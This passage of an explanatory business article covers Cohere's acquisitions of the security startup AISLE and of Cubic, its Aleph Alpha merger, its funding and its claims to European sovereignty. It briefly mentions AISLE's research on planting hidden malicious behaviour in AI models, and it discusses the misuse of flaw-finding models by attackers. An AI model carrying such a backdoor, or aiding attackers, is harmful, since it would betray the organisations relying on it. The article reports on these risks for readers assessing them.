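Answers are less clear-cut in security than in mathematics, however. A test can show that a program crashes without showing that the crash affects security, and curl's maintainers often disagree with AI tools' assessments of whether it does. Penalising a model for what it misses is also hard, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large program. A model trained only on automatic checks might improve most at finding errors that cause crashes. The calendar program with the missing guest-list check runs without crashing, so an automatic check would need to include rules about who is allowed to see what.

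AISLE has plenty of data that Cohere could use to train models. In June, Vlček wrote that AISLE's system had found thousands of further vulnerabilities that were validated but still lacked a fix or a CVE number. Cohere didn't say in its October announcement whether it will train models on these, on findings that maintainers rejected, or on customers' code. Training on unfixed flaws would be risky because a model might reveal them. Cohere seems unlikely to use customers' code, at least from private deployments, because AISLE has promised that it stays with the customer.

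A model that is better at finding flaws is also more useful to attackers, and Cohere named no safeguards against misuse in the October announcement. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that defenders could start securing important systems before similar models became widely available.

Cohere would have to change some of its usual practices to do the same. In May, it released Command A+, a model for governments and regulated industries, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, change and use it. A developer can't recall such a model or monitor how people use it. Private deployment causes a similar problem, because an air gap that keeps a bank's secrets from Cohere would also prevent it from seeing what a dishonest customer does. Cohere could vet its customers and avoid releasing its strongest security models openly,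 but the October announcement doesn't commit it to doing either.

In June, Fort wrote that AISLE finds and fixes vulnerabilities but doesn't chain them into working attacks. By October, AISLE was introducing a feature that proves whether a flaw is exploitable, which helps customers decide what to fix first. Such proof is still far from a complete attack, but it slightly blurs the distinction Fort made.

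### Which models will the system use?

It isn't clear which models found AISLE's 500 vulnerabilities. Fort attributed those found by June to "widely available or open-source-derived models". AISLE says it gives many narrow tasks to small specialist models and saves larger ones for work they do better. Fort's published experiments with very small models don't settle the matter, because he later described them as "toy experiments", distinct from AISLE's real performance, in the LessWrong discussion *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*

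AISLE offers air-gapped customers what it calls its proprietary models. These are probably adapted versions of open-weight models that other companies trained. Fort wrote that AISLE can run on fine-tuned, open-source-derived models. He also mentioned its "limited startup budget", which is unlikely to have covered training a large foundation model from scratch.

Cohere's two obvious candidates to replace them are Command A+ and North Mini Code. Cohere introduced North Mini Code in June as its first model for developers, and it can carry out programming tasks as an agent. An advantage of using Cohere's models is that their origin would be known. In July, AISLE published research on how easily someone can plant hidden malicious behaviour in a model, which is a good reason for a cautious ministry to ask who trained the model that reads its code.

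It is unclear whether Cohere's models are good enough at finding vulnerabilities, since the October announcement gives no results for them. AISLE's "system over model" argument implies that a decent model is often enough, but Vlček also wrote that replacing the model can change a security system's behaviour "at the deepest level". Fort had found that the best model varied from task to task, so using a single Cohere model throughout would probably make AISLE's system worse. A mixture of models seems more sensible, with Cohere's doing the tasks they are good at.

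This choice also affects customers. AISLE sold its system as "model-agnostic", meaning it can work with different models, including ones the customer already uses. This is part of the control it promised, because a bank that can change models doesn't depend on any one supplier. If Cohere tied the system to its own models, the bank would depend on Cohere instead of Anthropic. With an open model such as Command A+, it would at least have a copy that nobody could switch off.

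Cohere already describes the technology slightly differently from AISLE. Fort had argued that the system matters at least as much as the model, while Cohere wrote that the two "can reinforce each other". Cohere may well be right, and as a company that trains models, it has good reason to think so. But it didn't promise in October that customers would keep their choice of model.

### Cubic

Cohere also bought Cubic, a startup that uses AI to review code, alongside AISLE. BetaKit reported that Cubic is based in London, citing its profile at the startup investor Y Combinator. BetaKit knew of no earlier public sign of the deal, and Cohere did not disclose the price.

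In code review, a colleague traditionally checks a change before it goes into a program, whereas AISLE's main scanner also searches code that has been in use for years. The two companies' products overlap somewhat, since AISLE's pull-request tool also checks proposed changes. It looks for security problems, while general code review also covers ordinary bugs and code that is hard to maintain.

According to BetaKit, Cohere said that cubic's team and technology would help its own engineers spot vulnerabilities, improve their code and work faster. The team will also set up a "secure coding vertical" inside Cohere. A vertical is usually a line of business for a particular market, so Cohere probably plans to sell code review as well as use it.

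Cohere described AISLE and cubic as additions to the same sovereign AI platform, but listed cybersecurity and software development as separate areas. This suggests that cubic's team may work outside Vlček's division. If Cohere sells code review to banks and governments, it will compete with CodeRabbit, Greptile and GitLab, which already let customers run their tools privately.

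## How does the deal fit Cohere's expansion in Europe?

In 2026 Cohere agreed to buy or merge with four companies, all with a base in Europe. The largest deal, a merger with the German company Aleph Alpha, would give Cohere a second headquarters in Berlin and customers in European government. AISLE adds an office in Prague and a security product that those customers might buy.

### Aleph Alpha

Many people once saw Aleph Alpha as Germany's answer to OpenAI. It has since stopped developing large language models like those behind ChatGPT and turned to specialised AI applications for businesses, Mukherjee and Pasquini reported for Reuters in April 2026. But in the joint announcement of the merger plan that month, Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, said the company develops "specialized large language models for Europe". Both descriptions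 could be right if it now trains or adapts smaller models for narrow jobs.

In 2025, Aleph Alpha described HAL, a new way of splitting text into tokens, the short pieces that a language model reads. The company says HAL helps models handle text in unfamiliar languages (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That would be useful in the European Union, which has 24 official languages.

Many customers of Aleph Alpha, which Cohere is merging with, are public bodies in the European Union, and SiliconANGLE reported that the company named those relationships as a major reason for the merger. Public bodies tend to choose suppliers slowly, so a newcomer from Toronto might need years to win them. Cohere is not doing the deal for the revenue. Aleph Alpha took in less than €1 million in 2023, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, while Cohere's annual recurring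 revenue is in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

The companies did not disclose a price. Cohere's shareholders will own about 90 per cent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 per cent, according to the German daily Handelsblatt, cited in a news story that Infinity Compliance republished. The Financial Times put the combined company's value at around US$20 billion. If both reports are right, Aleph Alpha's owners will receive shares worth about US$2 billion, a lot for a company with so little revenue. The US$20 billion in headlines such as Deutscher's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (2026) is the value of both companies together, not what Cohere is paying.

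The two companies publicly call the deal a merger. But BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026) cites a person familiar with the deal, who said in April that Cohere, as the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha. The ownership split and the plan to call the combined company Cohere support that. Aleph Alpha's leaders will still have influence, since Scheer is to become Cohere's chief operating officer and co-founder Samuel Weinbach its chief research officer. The company will have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin and keep Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre.

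The main backer is Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl and Kaufland and is a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha. It committed €500 million (about US$600 million) to Cohere in "structured financing", which usually means an investment with special terms. Schwarz also owns the cloud service STACKIT, which its digital division calls the "technical backbone" of the venture. According to CFi.CN, the group is building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips. Schwarz will therefore be both an investor in Cohere and one of its suppliers, and Cohere may pay some of the money back to Schwarz for computing.

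AISLE appears to fit this plan well. The April announcement lists the public sector, finance, defence and energy among the target markets, and AISLE designed its private scanner for much the same buyers. Aleph Alpha has staff who know European officials, and AISLE has a partnership with the EU's cybersecurity agency and a public record of finding flaws. But Cohere's October announcement about AISLE doesn't mention STACKIT or any product combining AISLE's technology with Aleph Alpha's.

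### Has the merger closed?

The deal has probably not closed. The companies announced their plan on 24 April and signed a final agreement on 16 September, when Cohere wrote that the transaction still needed final regulatory approvals. BetaKit reported that day that the companies expected to close later in the year. BetaKit's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026) described the deal as in its "final steps" on 29 October, and on 13 November BetaKit still described it as "in the final stages". As of early December, neither company seems to have announced a closing, and no regulator seems to have published a decision.

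Cohere's post of 13 November listed the merger with Aleph Alpha among its completed deals, but linked Aleph Alpha's name to Cohere's September article about signing the agreement, not to news of a closing. The staff numbers also suggest that the merger was still pending. Cohere expected to have more than 1,000 employees after the merger, but BetaKit put its workforce at more than 800 in mid-November. Cohere may also have corrected its October announcement about AISLE, because WebWire's copy calls the Aleph Alpha deal an acquisition and the version on Cohere's site calls it a partnership.

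Merging companies generally have to operate separately until regulators approve the merger, so Cohere can't yet send Aleph Alpha's sales staff to German ministries with AISLE's scanner. Scheer's new post also begins only when the merger closes. If a regulator blocked the merger, Cohere would still own AISLE and its Prague office, but it would have to find most of its European government customers by itself.

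### Reliant AI

Reliant AI, which has offices in Montréal and Berlin, makes AI for drug and biotechnology companies. Cohere planned to build Reliant's technology into North for Pharma, a version of its own workplace platform, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The product's AI agents help staff with research, clinical development and scientific analysis. Cohere also took over Reliant's customer relationships, including those with the drug makers GSK and Kyowa Kirin.

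Cohere already had versions of its products for banks and telecoms companies, and it bought Reliant for the specialised models and tools that drug companies need. The AISLE purchase is similar in that Cohere is buying a small specialist company and connecting its work to a general platform. Reliant brought named customers, but AISLE's customers are mostly unknown.

### What has Cohere promised Prague?

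Cohere says it will make a "substantial long-term investment" in Prague and turn the city into its global centre for AI cybersecurity and autonomous security systems. In October it did not say how much it would spend, how many jobs it would create or by when. It repeated the promise in much the same words when the purchase closed.

AISLE's Prague base will become Cohere's Prague office, according to BetaKit. AISLE had only about 50 employees, some of them in other countries, so the global centre will probably start with fewer than 50 people. It could grow quickly, because Vlček ran Avast, which was based in Prague, and presumably knows many of the city's security engineers. But Cohere has set no target that anyone could check, so it could also keep its promise with a modest office.

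Cohere's promises to Canada are much more precise. In return for public money, it agreed to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in the country and to spend at least C$1.7 billion there on additional computing infrastructure, both by 2030. It must also report regularly on its progress.

The Czech government's view of the plan is unclear. Cohere's October announcement names no Czech official and mentions no Czech public money. The Czech press followed the sale closely, but its headlines were mostly about Vlček's career and the possible sale price, understandably, since Vlček is famous there and the investment has no figures to report.

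### Who is paying for the expansion?

On 29 October, two weeks after announcing the AISLE deal, Cohere announced the first close of its Series E funding round, meaning that some investors have completed their part while the round stays open to others. According to *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026), Cohere aims to raise up to C$7 billion and describes the round as the largest private financing ever for a Canadian technology company.

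Schwarz Group leads the round. The Canadian government, Bell Ventures and Bullhound Capital are new investors, while Nvidia, Inovia Capital and Prosperity7 Ventures had invested before. Cohere would not say how much they had committed, but its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it".

News reports give two valuations, C$35.7 billion and US$20.5 billion, which differ even after conversion because Bloomberg's figure of US$20.5 billion leaves out the new money. Adding the full round of about US$5 billion gives roughly US$25.5 billion, which is almost exactly C$35.7 billion.

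| | Canadian dollars | US dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target for the round | Up to 7 billion | About 5 billion |
| Cohere's value before the new money | About 28.7 billion | 20.5 billion |
| Cohere's value if it raises the full amount | 35.7 billion | About 25.4 billion |
| Canadian government's planned investment | Up to 1.6 billion | Up to 1.14 billion |
| Schwarz Group's commitment | About 0.8 billion | About 0.6 billion |
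| Cohere's computing pledge in Canada | At least 1.7 billion | At least 1.2 billion |

The government's C$1.6 billion is a maximum. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) describes a commitment to buy shares in stages. Chang (2026), in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*, confirms that the sum is in Canadian dollars. It is unclear how much the government has paid so far. BetaKit reported in mid-November that Cohere had secured most of the round, and that amount may therefore include money that investors have promised but not yet paid.

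If the government invests the full amount on the same terms as everyone else, it will own about 4.5 per cent of Cohere. A stake of that size would not normally give it control, but the conditions give it some influence. Besides the jobs and the computing, Cohere must keep its incorporation and a headquarters in Canada, fund research partnerships there and continue to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government calls this a commercial investment and will profit if Cohere's value rises, but a purely commercial investor would be less likely to ask for jobs in a particular country.

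Canada had already promised Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing capacity in December 2024 (Government of Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere to scale-up AI compute*, 2024). This was the first investment under a C$2 billion national programme.

None of the conditions announced in October requires Cohere to spend money in Europe. The computing pledge alone is slightly larger than the government's whole investment, so Canada's money is in effect already committed to spending in Canada. The Prague centre will depend on the other investors and on Cohere's revenue. Cohere says its recurring revenue grew by more than 165 per cent in the year to September and that it now has 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier. It can probably afford the centre whatever happens to the government's later payments.

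### Is Cohere sovereign enough for Europe?

How well the deal fits depends on what a European customer wants to control. Fortune (2026) lists four priorities in national efforts to build sovereign AI: local companies that build powerful models, local infrastructure, control over data, and alignment with national or regional goals. Cohere's case is strongest on data, because private deployment keeps data under the customer's control, whoever owns the supplier.

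Cohere is harder to describe as a local company. Its headquarters in Berlin would give it senior managers and researchers in the European Union, but its agreement with the Canadian government keeps it incorporated in Canada. European customers would therefore still depend on a foreign government, which could in principle restrict what Cohere exports, as the American government did with Anthropic's models in June. A Canadian restriction seems much less likely, since Canada is trying to reduce its own dependence on the United States and wants European partners. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the Cohere investment on the first day of a summit between Canada and the EU.

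In a September press release, Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". These could resolve much of this objection if, for example, they let someone in Germany block a sale of the company to an American buyer, but it is unclear whether they are that strong.

Another problem is that the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that companies hold abroad, could apply to AISLE. The company has an office in San Francisco and may have been legally based in the United States. Cohere has offices worldwide, so the law may apply to it too. This matters to customers who use an online service, but much less to those who run the software on systems cut off from the internet.

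American companies also own part of Cohere. Nvidia, AMD Ventures and Salesforce Ventures took part in its 2025 funding round, according to The Star's *AI startup Cohere valued at $6.8 billion in latest fundraising* (2025). The size of their stakes is not public, and minority shareholders usually can't see customers' data or switch off a product. These stakes make Cohere less purely Canadian than the speeches suggest, but they are a weak reason for a European customer to avoid the company.

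The dependence on American technology is more serious. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI companies rely on, and the Government of Canada names the American companies Oracle and Dell among Cohere's close partners. The American cloud company CoreWeave even led the data centre project that Canada helped to finance in 2024. BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre* reports that some Canadian operators criticised the government for this. Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst replied that the company had chosen CoreWeave through a competitive process. That is a reasonable way to choose a supplier, but it shows that national ownership was not the deciding factor.

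Cohere plans to rely more on local suppliers in Europe. Chadwick told Reuters that the company would "commit to working with European infrastructure" and meet European sovereignty requirements (Mukherjee and Ersen, 2026). STACKIT gives it a German-owned cloud for this. Schwarz will probably still use American-designed chips in its data centres, because Europe makes no comparable ones in large numbers.

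However, depending on foreign chips is less risky for a customer than depending on a foreign online service. When Anthropic shut off its newest models in June, customers lost them the same evening. If the United States stopped selling chips to Germany, the ones already in STACKIT's data centres would keep working. Cohere would struggle to train larger models and take on more customers, and its products would slowly fall behind. But a hospital or ministry would have months or years to find a replacement.

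AISLE's staff in Prague strengthen Cohere's case in Europe. Governments often want the people who work on sensitive systems to be citizens or residents of an allied country, and the Czech Republic belongs to both the EU and NATO. A security company also has to help European customers when something goes wrong, which is easier from Prague than from Toronto, which is six hours behind.

Government support would be stronger evidence if it came with contracts. *Cohere Buys German AI Firm Aleph Alpha* (2026) reports that the German government backs the merger and plans to become a major customer, but this news digest is a weak source for an important claim. A large German order would show that a government with other options considers Cohere sovereign enough for its own work. Canada's support is weaker evidence about Europe, because Canada gains jobs, tax revenue and perhaps a profit if European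 customers choose Cohere.

Those customers could also choose the French company Mistral. BetaKit described Mistral and Cohere as the only leading AI labs outside the United States and China. Mistral raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of €21 billion, or C$33.7 billion including the new money, so investors value the two companies almost equally. A buyer who insists on an EU supplier will probably prefer Mistral. Cohere has a better chance with buyers who mainly want to run AI on their own machines and avoid relying on an American provider, especially if they also want AISLE to search their code for flaws.
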